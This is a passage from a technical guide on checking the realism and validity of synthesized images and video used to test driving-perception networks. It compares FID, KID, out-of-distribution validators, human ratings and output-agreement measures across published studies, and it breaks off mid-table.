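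A team that wants a model to rate fog should first collect human ratings for a few hundred images, including real fog and broken frames. It can then check, image by image, whether the model's ratings match the human average as closely as one person's ratings match the average of the others. The team should do this separately for real and synthesized images, because a model that rates only synthesized fog too highly would hide the gap the study is trying to measure. Each new generator needs a new sample of human ratings, since it may produce new kinds of faults.

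## Reading cases where the measures disagree

Distances between image sets, scores for single images and human ratings often conflict for the same synthesized frames. Averaging them would hide the conflict, which usually has a cause a team can find. Depending on the cause, the team should discard the frames, keep them, or stop relying on one of the scores.

### People see an improvement that FID misses

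*GeoSim* (Chen, Rong and colleagues, 2021) inserts vehicles into real driving frames. The team rebuilt about 8,000 cars in 3D from camera and lidar recordings, placed them in free positions on the road, and used a network to blend each car into its new scene. A graphics engine added the car's shadow. Judges chose the more realistic of two images with the same background, one from GeoSim and one from another method. The team also computed the FID between each method's images and real ones.

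| Method | Choices in favor of full GeoSim | FID of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame generated from an outline of the scene | 99.3% | 43.2 |
| Car pasted in from another photograph | 98.5% | 22.1 |
| Part of the frame repainted by a network | 94.3% | 20.3 |
| Car rendered from a computer-aided design (CAD) model | 94.3% | 17.3 |
| GeoSim without shadows | 71.9% | 13.7 |
| Full GeoSim | – | 14.3 |

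FID matches the judges' preferences where the differences are large, but not for shadows. Judges preferred the version with shadows in 71.9 percent of pairs, although its FID was slightly worse. Judges had instructions to consider shadows, which probably raised that percentage somewhat. Still, a car with no shadow seems to float, and a tester would want a realism score to reflect that.

FID probably didn't reflect the improvement because Chen and colleagues computed it on full frames. Most of each frame is an untouched photograph, and the shadow darkens only a strip of road. If the reference set included the same frames without the added cars, leaving out the shadow would also keep an image closer to the reference. The shadows were also flawed because the graphics engine lit every scene as if the day were cloudy. The rise of 0.6 could also be noise, since Chen and colleagues report no spread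 for FID.

A tester who sees this pattern should compute the distributional distance on crops around the alteration. For inserted cars, this means comparing crops of each car and the road beneath it with crops of real cars at similar distances from the camera. The tester should first check that the score can detect the fault. If crops with and without shadows get about the same FID, for example, the tester should rely on human choices instead.

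FID scores can also differ from human ratings of entire images. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment up to that time on how realistic people find generated images. None of the 17 automatic metrics they tested correlated strongly with human judgment. Some of those metrics measure variety or memorization instead of realism. But FID is supposed to track realism, and it did not reflect how realistic people found the images from diffusion models. A driving team that uses FID to choose between a GAN and a diffusion model might therefore pick the GAN even if people prefer the diffusion model's images.

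Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 as the feature extractor to address this disagreement. Later researchers adopted it, but it has not solved the problem, and Yang and colleagues still call for human evaluation.

Stein and colleagues also found that generators memorize some training images on small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10, though not necessarily on ImageNet. A fog generator trained on a few hundred photographs might do the same. Its copies would get excellent FID and human ratings but add nothing to the test. A tester with a small training set should therefore compare each synthesized frame with the most similar training photographs.

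In driving video, human and automatic rankings can be fairly close. For the WorldLens benchmark, Liang and colleagues measured the Fréchet video distance (FVD) of six generators and had ten annotators rate the videos from 1 to 10. They also cropped vehicles from the videos and recorded how confidently a classifier recognized them.

| Generator | FVD (lower = better) | Overall realism, rated by people | Vehicle realism, rated by people | Classifier's confidence in vehicles |
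|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 58.1 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 28.0% |
| OpenDWM | 90.4 | 2.21 | 2.76 | 34.0% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127.1 | 2.26 | 2.72 | 24.2% |
| X-Scene | 179.7 | 2.08 | 2.22 | 24.0% |
| DreamForge | 189.8 | 2.20 | 2.04 | 27.0% |
| MagicDrive | 222.0 | 2.06 | 2.04 | 26.2% |

The FVD ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by overall realism, and the two agree on the best and the worst generator. With only six generators, the correlation is very uncertain. The ratings are also bunched at the bottom of the scale. For overall realism, at least three quarters of each generator's videos got a 2, the lowest score that any video received, so the averages depend on a minority of videos. OpenDWM and DreamForge differ by only 0.005 points before rounding, so their order isn't meaningful. The scale probably contributed to the bunching, because it reserved 10 for real footage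 and 9 for videos almost indistinguishable from it. Side-by-side comparisons of videos would separate the generators better.

The classifier's ranking correlates at only 0.37 with people's ranking by vehicle realism. People ranked DriveDreamer-2's vehicles second, while the classifier ranked them fifth. The classifier learned to name objects in photographs, so its confidence mainly reflects whether a crop is recognizable as a vehicle. Its score, Subject Fidelity, is therefore closer to a test of validity than of realism, despite its name. A smeared but unmistakable car could score well, and a realistic car that is small or half hidden could score badly.

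### An OOD score disagrees with people about validity

Riccio and Tonella compared people's judgments with those of two autoencoder-based validators, SelfOracle and DAIV. None of their images show driving scenes, but they published full counts of agreement and disagreement, so readers can see how such validators err.

They used five programs that generate images to fool a classifier:

- DeepXplore changes the lighting of an existing image or adds patches to it.
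- DLFuzz adds faint noise to an existing image.
- Sinvad alters the code from which a generative model makes an image.
- Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generative model's early layers.
- DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline, changes the outline and draws it again.

Each program made 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, all meant to show a 5. Every program except DeepJanus also made 20 pictures of pizza for an ImageNet classifier. Each image went to two of the 220 Amazon Mechanical Turk assessors, who labeled it or answered that it did not belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella dropped the 166 images, out of 1,080, on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. The table shows how often each validator agreed with the assessors on the remaining images.

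| Program | Handwritten digits: DAIV / SelfOracle | House numbers: DAIV / SelfOracle | ImageNet: both validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 11% / 16% | 46% / 75% | 90% |
| DLFuzz | 40% / 100% | 96% / 96% | 100% |
| Sinvad | 98% / 100% | 90% / 90% | 60% |
| Feature Perturbations | 91% / 99% | 80% / 81% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 96% / 100% | 39% / 38% | – |
| Average | 67% / 83% | 70% / 76% | 87% |

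The validators' agreement with people averages 78 percent overall, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted every image would have averaged about 88 percent. On ImageNet both validators accepted every image, so their 87 percent agreement is just the share of images that people accepted.

It is more informative to count the bad images that a validator catches. People rejected 95 images in total. DAIV caught 40 of these and SelfOracle caught 29, mostly because both validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, good and bad. Among the other 65 bad images, DAIV caught 10 and SelfOracle caught none. (SelfOracle's threshold was extremely lenient.)

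The measures disagree most strikingly on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People accepted 75 of them and rejected 18. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. A different threshold would not help, because any threshold strict enough to reject the 18 would still reject the 60. DAIV made the same kind of error, rejecting 65 of the 75 and accepting all 18.

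The validators rejected the good digits because of their backgrounds. Every training image had a black background, and DeepXplore's lighting change often turned it gray. People ignore a gray background when they read a digit, but an autoencoder has to rebuild every pixel. The same lighting change made some images almost entirely white or black. Such images may account for many of the 18 bad digits, since an autoencoder can easily rebuild a nearly uniform picture. If so, the weakness that reconstruction error may have with blank gray frames has already caused validator errors. A steering network's validator could similarly reject a readable frame with an unusual color cast and accept fog so thick that no road is visible.

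DeepJanus draws house numbers in black and white, a different style from the color photographs used for training. People could still read 46 of the generated numbers, but both validators rejected all 46. For a driving team with footage from many places and seasons, the greater risk is a validator that accepts images it should reject, as both did after training on the varied images of ImageNet.

Even if an image is valid according to both an OOD score and human raters, its label may have changed. People accepted 90 percent of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. For the rest, the classifier may have been right when it was counted as wrong. Across the five programs, an average of only 38 percent of the valid house numbers kept their label. The same problem would occur in driving if a convincing snow scene showed the road bending the opposite way from the original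 image.

Before using an OOD score as a filter, a tester should have people label about 100 frames that it accepts and 100 that it rejects. The tester should publish how many frames people accepted and rejected in each group, so that readers can work out how a program that accepts everything would have done. If people accept most of the rejected frames, the tester should look for a trait those frames share, such as brightness, and add harmless variation of that kind to the validator's training images. Riccio and Tonella suggest doing this with faint noise. If people reject many of the accepted frames, more training data may make the problem worse, as it seems to have done with ImageNet. The tester then needs to check the frame's content, such as whether the road is still visible.

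### The distance is the same but only some images are recognizable

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, tested networks on combinations of simple alterations, such as brightness, contrast, scaling and shifting. Each alteration has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5, so four alterations give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Their program, TestifAI, runs only the combinations with at most two alterations and trains a model to predict the network's accuracy on the others. The networks included one that detects objects in Udacity driving images and one that recognizes German traffic signs.

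Severe combinations can ruin an image, so Arif and colleagues also measured the KID between altered and unaltered images. They propose that users set a limit on KID and treat failures above it as the result of invalid inputs. In one example, two versions of a picture had the same total severity of 10, but only the one with the lower KID (0.043, compared with 0.088) looked valid. A limit of about 0.06 seemed to work for that dataset.

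The limit failed in other examples. Some recognizable images had the same KID as unrecognizable ones, and some images with a higher KID were easier to recognize than images with a lower one. Arif and colleagues judged recognizability by eye, without a rating study, so nobody knows how often the limit fails.

The measures disagree partly because KID measures how far the features have moved but not whether the change matters for the task. Making a road frame much brighter could move the features as far as blurring its lane markings, but only the blur would stop a person from steering. KID also rises with any alteration, whether or not a real camera could produce it, because the reference images are unaltered.

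KID also describes a whole set of images, while validity belongs to each image separately. The same increase in darkness may leave a noon frame readable and turn an evening frame black. Suppose a share ε of a set is ruined and the other images still match the reference set. On average, the KID of the whole set is then

$$\mathrm{KID}_{\text{set}} = \varepsilon^2 \, \mathrm{KID}_{\text{ruined}}$$

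where the last term is the KID of the ruined images alone. The square appears because KID is a squared distance. If the ruined images have a KID of 0.9 and make up a tenth of the set, the whole set has a KID of only 0.009. It would easily pass a limit of 0.06, although one image in ten is useless.

A tester should therefore set a separate KID limit for each type of alteration. For fog, the tester could produce frames at five or six densities and ask drivers to steer by a sample from each. The tester can then find the density at which drivers begin to give very different answers or say they are unsure, and use the KID at that density as the limit for this fog filter only. Dark and bright source images need separate samples because they may become unreadable at different densities. KID can still help testers decide which combinations people should look at first.

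### The least realistic images find the most failures

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* gives a reason to be cautious about favoring a generator because its images expose many failures. The study altered frames from the Udacity simulator in three ways. Instruction editing changes the whole frame according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting leaves the road unchanged and repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a step that reworks the entire repainted frame, guided by the edges in the original.

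People rated 90 single images for realism from 1 to 5, with 18 from each method, 18 from the simulator and 18 real photographs. They found instruction editing clearly the least realistic of the three methods. Refinement did slightly better than plain inpainting. The study then ran four steering networks in the simulator under nine altered conditions and counted collisions and departures from the lane:

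| Conditions | Instruction editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, summer, afternoon (closest to the training data) | 35 | 12 | 22 |
| Autumn, desert, winter | 124 | 24 | 20 |
| Dust storm, forest, night (furthest from the training data) | 252 | 61 | 50 |
| All failures | 411 | 97 | 92 |
| Average reconstruction error, lowest to highest group | 0.074 to 0.218 | 0.067 to 0.078 | 0.070 to 0.082 |

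Instruction editing produced 411 of the 600 failures. According to the study, two likely reasons are that the less realistic images may have misled the networks and that the images were further from the training data. A third possibility is that the networks have a real weakness that the other methods don't expose. For example, inpainting leaves the road clean, so it can't reveal that a network fails when there is dust on the road.

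In the conditions closest to the training data, the three methods have almost equal reconstruction errors, but instruction editing caused 35 failures, while the other two methods caused 12 and 22. Novelty, at least as measured by an autoencoder, can't easily explain this difference, so artifacts probably played some part. However, the counts are small, and failures from the same drive are not independent.

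The four networks also responded differently. The one based on a vision transformer failed about as often with instruction editing, the least realistic method (49 times), as with refinement, the most realistic (46 times). It failed 33 times with inpainting. The other three failed 362 times with instruction editing and only 46 times with refinement. If artifacts caused these failures, they affected some kinds of network far more than others.

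Retraining provides some evidence that the weakness is real. After further training on a mixture of original and altered images, the networks made 35 percent fewer errors on average in the simulator's own weather conditions, and up to 82 percent fewer in fog. Images containing only misleading artifacts would be unlikely to help this much. But the study reports no comparison with networks trained equally long on the original images alone, and varied training images often make a network more robust even if they look unrealistic.

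People may also have rated different images from the ones on which the networks failed. They rated the output of the diffusion models, which take about one to two seconds per frame, too slow for driving in a simulator. For the drives, the study apparently used faster CycleGANs trained to imitate the diffusion models. It kept the version of each CycleGAN with the lowest FID, measured against the diffusion images. A low FID here therefore means that a CycleGAN copies the diffusion model closely, including its artifacts. The CycleGANs may also have added artifacts of their own.

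An experiment could separate the three explanations:

1. Record a drive and alter the same frames with every method. Run the networks on these fixed frames, so that one steering mistake does not change what the camera sees next.
2. For each frame, record the change in steering angle, the reconstruction error and the average realism rating. People should rate exactly the images that the networks receive.
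3. Add a "no change" edit, which asks each generator for the weather and time of day that the frame already shows.
4. Compare frames that have similar reconstruction errors but different realism ratings, then frames that have similar ratings but different errors.
5. Run the networks on the simulator's own night or fog at the same points on the track. These networks learned to drive in the simulator, so its night is the real thing for them.

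| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The networks fail after a "no change" edit | Artifacts |
| At similar reconstruction errors, they fail more on less realistic frames | Artifacts |
| At similar realism, they fail more on less familiar frames | Novelty |
| They fail at the same points in the simulator's own night or fog | Real weakness |

More than one explanation can be true. For example, a network that fails because real fog is new to it still has a real weakness. The comparison at similar reconstruction errors is limited because a hard edge or a strange texture itself raises the error. The "no change" edit avoids this problem and takes the least effort of any part of the experiment, so it is a good starting point for a small team.

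A team needs about 200 independent frames in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10 and 20 percent, so the drive has to cover many different places. Until the team has such results, it should not rank generators by the number of failures they expose.

### A table for diagnosis

The checks below are listed roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. In every case, the tester should look at a few dozen of the relevant frames before doing more calculations, because a missing shadow or a blank frame is often obvious.

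| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | What to do if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reject frames with a low OOD score | The frames are nearly blank, or the validator's training data is very varied | Score some blank and scrambled frames | Stop using the score to accept frames, and check whether the road is visible |
| People accept frames with a high OOD score | The weather is new, or a harmless feature such as brightness is unusual | Score real photographs of the same weather | Keep the frames, and retrain the validator if the feature is harmless |
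| People prefer one version, but its FID is no better | The change covers few pixels, or the reference set is unsuitable | Compute FID on crops, with and without the fault | Rely on people's choices for this fault |
| FID separates two generators, but ratings do not | The ratings are bunched at one end of the scale | Ask for side-by-side choices | Use the choices to rank the generators |
| FID and ratings are both excellent, and the training set was small | The generator has copied its training images | Find the most similar training image for each frame | Remove the copies |
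| Two sets have the same KID, but people can label only one | Only one of the alterations affects the task, or a minority of frames is ruined | Have people label frames at each strength of each alteration | Set a separate limit for each alteration |
| The frames look valid, but the network's "wrong" answers seem right | The generator changed the label | Have people label the frames without seeing the source images | Correct the labels or remove the frames |
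| The least realistic frames cause the most failures | Artifacts, novelty or a real weakness | Try a "no change" edit, then compare frames of similar novelty | If the network fails after a "no change" edit, repair the generator and repeat the test |

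## Testing a network on matched real and synthesized images

Measuring behavioral agreement requires matched pairs, each with a real image and a synthesized image of the same scene from the same viewpoint. The tester crops and resizes both images in the same way, runs the network on each, and compares the outputs. The result applies only to that network, because another one may be sensitive to different flaws.

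### Find matched pairs

Virtual copies of recorded drives provide the easiest matched pairs to obtain. KITTI is a set of drives recorded in Germany, and Virtual KITTI 2 contains rendered copies in which the camera follows the original path frame by frame. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses these pairs to study a steering network and two segmenters, one for drivable road and one for lane lines. *C-DFF* (2026) warns that misaligned pairs inflate the measured differences, so it is worth overlaying a few dozen pairs to check their alignment before running any network.

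Misalignment and poor realism can both lower a detector's score, and it can be hard to tell them apart. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt South Korean drives in a simulator whose roads and buildings copy two real districts. They replaced each recorded vehicle with a similar one from a library, rendered the scene, and used a diffusion model to make the frames look like photographs. Three detectors trained on real images kept 48 to 58 percent of their usual accuracy on the plain renderings and 59 to 69 percent on the translated frames. But the corners of the simulated vehicles were on average about 0.57 meters from the real ones, and Lim and colleagues scored the detections against the real positions. A detector that located a simulated car perfectly could still score lower. Scoring the same detections against the simulator's own vehicle positions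 would show how much of the loss comes from misplaced vehicles.

Re-rendered frames usually align better. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a model that learns the 3D appearance of a scene from recorded images and can render it from other viewpoints. They trained the model on some frames of each drive and rendered the others, so every rendering had a matching photograph. They left out night drives and heavy rain, conditions that testers often most want to check, because the available models could not handle lens flare and water spray.

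Two cameras on one car can provide pairs from the same instant. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) converts dashcam video into the views of eight cameras on the roof of a self-driving car. Its test set includes 1,000 sequences from a car that also had a camera on its bumper, so each generated roof view has a real counterpart with the same traffic and light. Wang, Sun and colleagues ran a segmenter on the real and generated views and showed examples where the results looked alike, but they did not report an agreement score.

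For bad weather, the tester needs photographs of one place in different conditions. *ACDC* (2021) is a dataset of scenes photographed both in clear weather and in fog, rain, snow or darkness. It has about 1,000 images of each adverse condition, all from Switzerland, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). A tester can add fog to the clear photograph and compare the result with the foggy one, with a few precautions:

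- The photographs match only roughly, because the dataset pairs them by satellite position. *BTSeg* (2023), a study of segmentation in bad weather, kept only 277 of 400 fog pairs and 319 of 400 snow pairs after filtering.
- Traffic changes from day to day, so the comparison should cover things that stay put, such as the road area and signs.
- The camera was in front of the windshield in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Some of the difference between the photographs may therefore come from the glass.
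- The added fog should be as dense as the fog in the real photograph.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a newer dataset that covers a campus, a highway, a residential area and a rural road, each in fog, rain, snow and three kinds of light. The dataset is small, and the tester would still have to find frames taken at the same spot.

### Compare outputs as well as accuracy

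A network can be equally accurate on real and synthesized images and still produce different outputs. Suppose a street contains four cars, A, B, C and D. A detector finds A, B and C in the real image and A, B and D in the synthesized one. It finds three of the four cars both times, so its accuracy is the same, but one detection in three has changed. If C is the car directly ahead, the difference is serious. Similarly, a network that steers 2 degrees too far left in real fog and 2 degrees too far right in synthesized fog has the same absolute error in both, but its outputs differ by 4 degrees.

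Detection agreement measures how differently a detector behaves on matched real and synthesized images by treating the detections on one image as the truth for the other. *UniSim* (2023) used an early version that took only the detections on the real image as the truth and computed average precision. Average precision measures what share of the detections are correct as less confident ones are included and more of the objects are found.

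The one-way version can fail to penalize phantom objects. Suppose the detector finds three cars in the real image. In the synthesized image it finds the same three and, with less confidence, a car that does not exist. With the real detections as the truth, average precision is 1, because the phantom ranks below all three correct detections. With the synthesized detections as the truth, the real detections match only three of the four cars, and the score is 0.75. Averaging the two directions gives 0.875, so the phantom lowers the score.

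Lindström and colleagues average both directions. Instead of plain average precision, they use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), from the driving dataset nuScenes. Half of it is average precision, and the other half reflects errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. For agreement, they match detections that lie within 2 meters of each other. They tested three detectors trained on real images:

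| Detector | NDS on real frames | NDS on rendered frames | Relative drop | Detection agreement (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 39.8 | 28.8 | 27.6% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 43.1 | 31.6 | 26.7% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 48.5 | 42.7 | 12.0% | 76.6 |

FCOS3D and PETR lost almost the same share of their accuracy, but PETR's detections agreed much better. BEVFormer lost only 12 percent, though its agreement was more than 23 points short of perfect. Agreement was also lower for distant objects. (Lindström and colleagues also compared agreement with image metrics such as FID.)

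Training the detectors further on rendered images can raise agreement, which rose from 46.3 to 58.7 for FCOS3D. But this changes the network under test, so the results apply to the car only if it uses the retrained version. Retraining can also lower a detector's score on real frames, as it did for PETR, whose score fell from 43.1 to 40.0.

Instance Performance Difference (IPD) compares how well a detector does on each object. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, define it using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each of *n* objects, they take the IoU between the object's true box and the detector's best box, once in the real image and once in the synthesized image:

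$$\mathrm{IPD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{IoU}_i^{\text{real}} - \mathrm{IoU}_i^{\text{syn}}\right|$$

In the four-car example, let the IoU be 0.8 for every car the detector finds and 0 for every car it misses. The average IoU is 0.6 in both images. The differences are 0 for A and B and 0.8 for C and D, so IPD is 0.4.

Chen and Negrut tried IPD on photographs of an artificial lunar landscape and two sets of rendered copies. With a rock detector trained on the photographs, IPD was 0.23 for one way of rendering light on the surface and 0.32 for the other, so for that detector the first set was the better substitute for the photographs. IPD suits pairs that don't align perfectly, because it compares each detection with the true box in its own image. However, it covers only objects that exist, so it would not count a car detected where there is none.

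Other outputs need other comparisons. For a steering network, the tester can record the difference between the angles predicted for the two images and count the pairs in which it exceeds a tolerance. For a segmenter, the IoU of the two predicted road areas works well. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (2024) compares a classifier's probabilities for all categories and checks whether the most likely category is the same for both images.

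Simple agreement rates can overstate how similarly a model behaves on real and synthesized images. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes of a car's interior in a real car, ran a scene-description model three times on each image, and took the majority answer. The model was right on both images or wrong on both for 89 percent of the features compared. But a model that is right 90 percent of the time on each kind of image would reach 82 percent agreement by chance alone. Cohen's kappa would correct for this, as it does for human raters. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which comparing the answers directly would avoid.

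### Networks that give a different answer each time

Some driving networks choose among several plausible paths at random, so two runs on the same image can differ. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, test such a network on real videos and on videos generated with the same road layout, traffic, weather and time of day. Their Behavior Permutation Test has four steps:

1. Run the network ten times on the real video and ten times on the generated one, and record the planned paths.
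2. Measure the distance from each path to the nearest path in the other group, and average these distances over both groups.
3. Shuffle the 20 paths into two new groups of ten and compute the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Fail the scene if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled distances exceed the original one.

A perfect generator would pass about 95 percent of scenes, since the test fails 5 percent by chance. The generated videos passed 69.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues call a broadly similar response. As a check, they removed the other vehicles' positions from the generator's input. The vehicles then appeared in very different places, but 55.3 percent of scenes still passed, perhaps because the other vehicles often don't affect the path. The original pass rate was only about 36 percent of the way from 55.3 percent to the 95 percent expected of a perfect generator.

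A pass also doesn't prove the responses are the same. With ten paths per video, the test may miss a small difference, and a network whose paths vary widely will pass more easily. UniSim instead measures the size of the difference, as the distance between the end points of two 5-second plans. Reporting this distance next to the pass rate would show whether the end points in failed cases are centimeters or meters apart.

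### Decide which differences matter

A detector may lose a car 200 meters away in the synthesized image and find every nearby car in both images. The outputs differ, but for emergency braking at low speed the difference is harmless. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, therefore define four kinds of fidelity for a single image:

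| Kind of fidelity | What must match between the synthesized image and a real image of the same scenario |
|---|---|
| Input-value | The pixels, within a chosen distance |
| Latent-feature | The features in chosen layers of the network under test, within a chosen distance |
| Output-value | The network's outputs, within a chosen distance |
| Safety-aware | The network's findings about everything that affects safety |

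Suppose a real scene contains a near car and a far car. If the detector finds both in the photograph but misses only the far car in the synthesized image, the synthesized image lacks output-value fidelity but has safety-aware fidelity. If it finds both in the photograph but misses the near car in the synthesized image, the synthesized image has neither. If it misses the near car in both images, safety-aware fidelity holds because the synthesized image reproduces a real fault in the detector.

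Even when a synthesized image matches a real one almost pixel for pixel, the remaining difference can change the network's output. Cheng and colleagues compare this problem to adversarial examples, images with changes that people can't see but that alter a network's output. Images with matching features can also produce different outputs.

The formal definitions are lenient in one respect, because the network's output on a synthesized image has to match its output on only one real image that fits the scenario description. If the description is just "two cars in rain", very many real images fit it, and the network will probably produce the same output on at least one of them. A matched pair is a stricter test because the real image is chosen in advance.

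Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to 90 KITTI photographs and three detectors. They made one altered copy of each photograph in the style of the CARLA simulator and two with a diffusion model, one guided by the photograph's outlines and the other by its depth map. They then counted large objects that a detector found in one image of a pair and missed in the other, using size as a rough stand-in for safety. After choosing the best filter settings for each case, they found that the detector FCOS had 105 such disagreements on the CARLA-style images and 216 on the outline-guided ones, while the detector SSD300 had 105 and 107. A generator that is clearly worse than another for one detector may therefore be about as good for a different detector.

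The filters changed contrast, brightness and sharpness. For the CARLA-style images and a third detector, Faster R-CNN, disagreements ranged from 215 at the best setting to 244 at the worst. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings on the same 90 pairs, so the improvement might be smaller on new images. A team that tunes a fog filter this way should leave some pairs out of the tuning for a final check.

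### Measure the floor

Two real photographs of the same scene also produce slightly different outputs. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), which introduced a forerunner of IPD, points out that small differences in initial conditions can change what a detector finds. Agreement scores therefore need a floor, as FID does, and here it is the difference in outputs between two real images of the same scene. Lindström and colleagues list an agreement of 100 for real frames in one comparison, but that score comes from comparing detections with themselves. If the outputs for two real photographs typically agreed at 85, BEVFormer's score of 76.6 would look much better.

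Repeated drives along one route can supply the floor, the difference in a network's outputs between two real drives in the same weather. *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses Ithaca365, a dataset of repeated drives along a 15-kilometer route in sun, rain, snow and darkness. It samples about 10,000 images from each drive, mostly a meter apart. To test synthesized snow, researchers could match images from two snowy drives by position and compare the network's outputs on them. They could then add snow to images from a sunny drive and compare the outputs with those from one of the snowy drives.

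Suppose a network's steering angles on two real snowy drives have a root-mean-square difference of 1.5 degrees, and its angles on real and synthesized snow differ by 2.0 degrees. If variation between drives and the effect of synthesis are independent, the squares of their contributions add, so synthesis accounts for √(2.0² − 1.5²), or about 1.3 degrees. The pairs in both comparisons must be equally well aligned, so the tester should allow the same maximum distance between camera positions in each.

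When a rendered copy has exactly the same viewpoint as the real image, a second drive sets the floor too high because the camera has moved. The tester can instead make small changes to the real image that an ordinary camera might produce, such as a slightly different exposure or a shift of one or two pixels. Neighboring video frames give an upper limit for the floor. The tester should also run the network twice on an identical image, in case its outputs vary at random. Simulators can vary between runs too. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that this variation makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure but is not part of the gap.

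### Compare groups when no pairs exist

Without a real photograph of the scene at night, the tester can compare the network's responses to a group of real night images with its responses to a group of synthesized ones. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares the distributions of a network's errors on real and translated images. A statistical test could not distinguish the two distributions for one translator in vehicle detection, a CycleGAN, and for three translators in lane keeping. The test had high statistical power, so it would probably have detected a large difference. But two groups of images can produce the same distribution of errors even if the network fails in completely different situations.

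As with FID, the two groups being compared need similar roads and traffic. In *Drive&Gen*, Wang and colleagues report how far planned paths were from the correct ones over 5 seconds. The average error was about 2 percent lower on real night drives than on all real drives, probably because there is less traffic at night. In generated videos with the same traffic, it was about 1 percent higher at midnight than at noon. Simply comparing real night drives with all real drives would therefore confuse the effect of darkness with that of traffic.

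The error on real rainy drives was 13 percent higher than on all real drives, but adding rain to generated videos raised the error by only 2 percent. The generated rain may be too gentle, which would make the network seem more accurate in rain than it is, or the real rainy drives may have had more difficult traffic. A tester could compare real wet and dry drives with similar roads, speeds and numbers of vehicles to see whether the 13 percent gap shrinks.

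New viewpoints cause a similar problem. Lindström and colleagues rendered scenes as if the car had moved sideways and adjusted the original detections to the new position. For a retrained BEVFormer, agreement fell from 77.4 with no shift to 68.3 at 1 meter and 59.5 at 2 meters. Some of this drop would also occur with a real camera, because a sideways move can hide one car behind another. A few real drives in the neighboring lane would help show how much of the drop is due to the move itself.

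### Check that the synthesis has not hidden faults

Image translators make simulator frames look more like a network's training images, on which the network usually does well. Translation can therefore remove false alarms, but it might also remove the difficulties that expose real faults. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, Amini and Nejati (2024) studied this risk with three translators: CycleGAN, neural style transfer, and their own SAEVAE, which uses two autoencoders. They tested four steering networks on BeamNG simulator frames, and the object detector YOLOv5 on Virtual KITTI.

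The images in each set were run through a network, and the clusters that their features formed were counted to estimate how many faults the set could reveal. The idea is that failures in the same cluster probably have the same cause.

| Test images | Autumn | Chauffeur | Dave2 | Epoch | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator frames | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Translated by SAEVAE | 83 | 82 | 104 | 50 | 2 |
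| Translated by CycleGAN | 98 | 94 | 82 | 80 | 3 |
| Translated by style transfer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The number of clusters fell in only two of 15 cases, and Amini and Nejati conclude that translators do not reduce the number of faults revealed. The cluster counts are weak evidence for this, because they describe clustering the test images in general, not just the ones that caused errors. A jump from 2 clusters to 83 may mean only that the features became more spread out. The number of clusters could also rise even if the original faults disappeared.

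Another of their measures, the share of surprising images, gives more reason for concern. They counted an image as surprising if its features had an unusually large Mahalanobis distance from those of the training images. CycleGAN lowered this share by 96 percentage points for Dave2 and 69 points for Epoch, and SAEVAE lowered it by 39 points for Epoch. The other changes were mostly small. Translators are supposed to make images more familiar, but a test set with almost no surprising images may have lost its hard cases.

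Amini and Nejati also tested the steering networks on 100 random simulated roads. With SAEVAE, the average number of times the car left its lane fell for all four networks, for example from 2.47 to 1.47 for Chauffeur. They treat this as a reduction in errors caused by unfamiliar images. It could also mean that the translator hid some faults. They can't tell from their data, because the "real" images for steering came from Udacity's simulator and there were no real drives for comparison. KITTI does have real photographs, but YOLOv5's average precision on them was only 0.014 out of 1, too low for its failures to be informative.

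Realistic translation does not always reduce failures. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) used a GAN to turn simulator scenes into realistic street images, and searched for scenes whose translated images made a road segmenter fail. The segmenter had lower accuracy and more varied failures than in a search without the GAN. But they warn that the GAN's images may not match the simulator's labels, so some failures may be false alarms. The number of failures alone therefore can't show whether a translator is hiding real faults or creating false ones.

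Matched pairs can. Suppose a team tests a network on 1,000 pairs of real and synthesized fog:

| | Fails on synthesized fog | Passes on synthesized fog |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on real fog | 20 | 30 |
| Passes on real fog | 30 | 920 |

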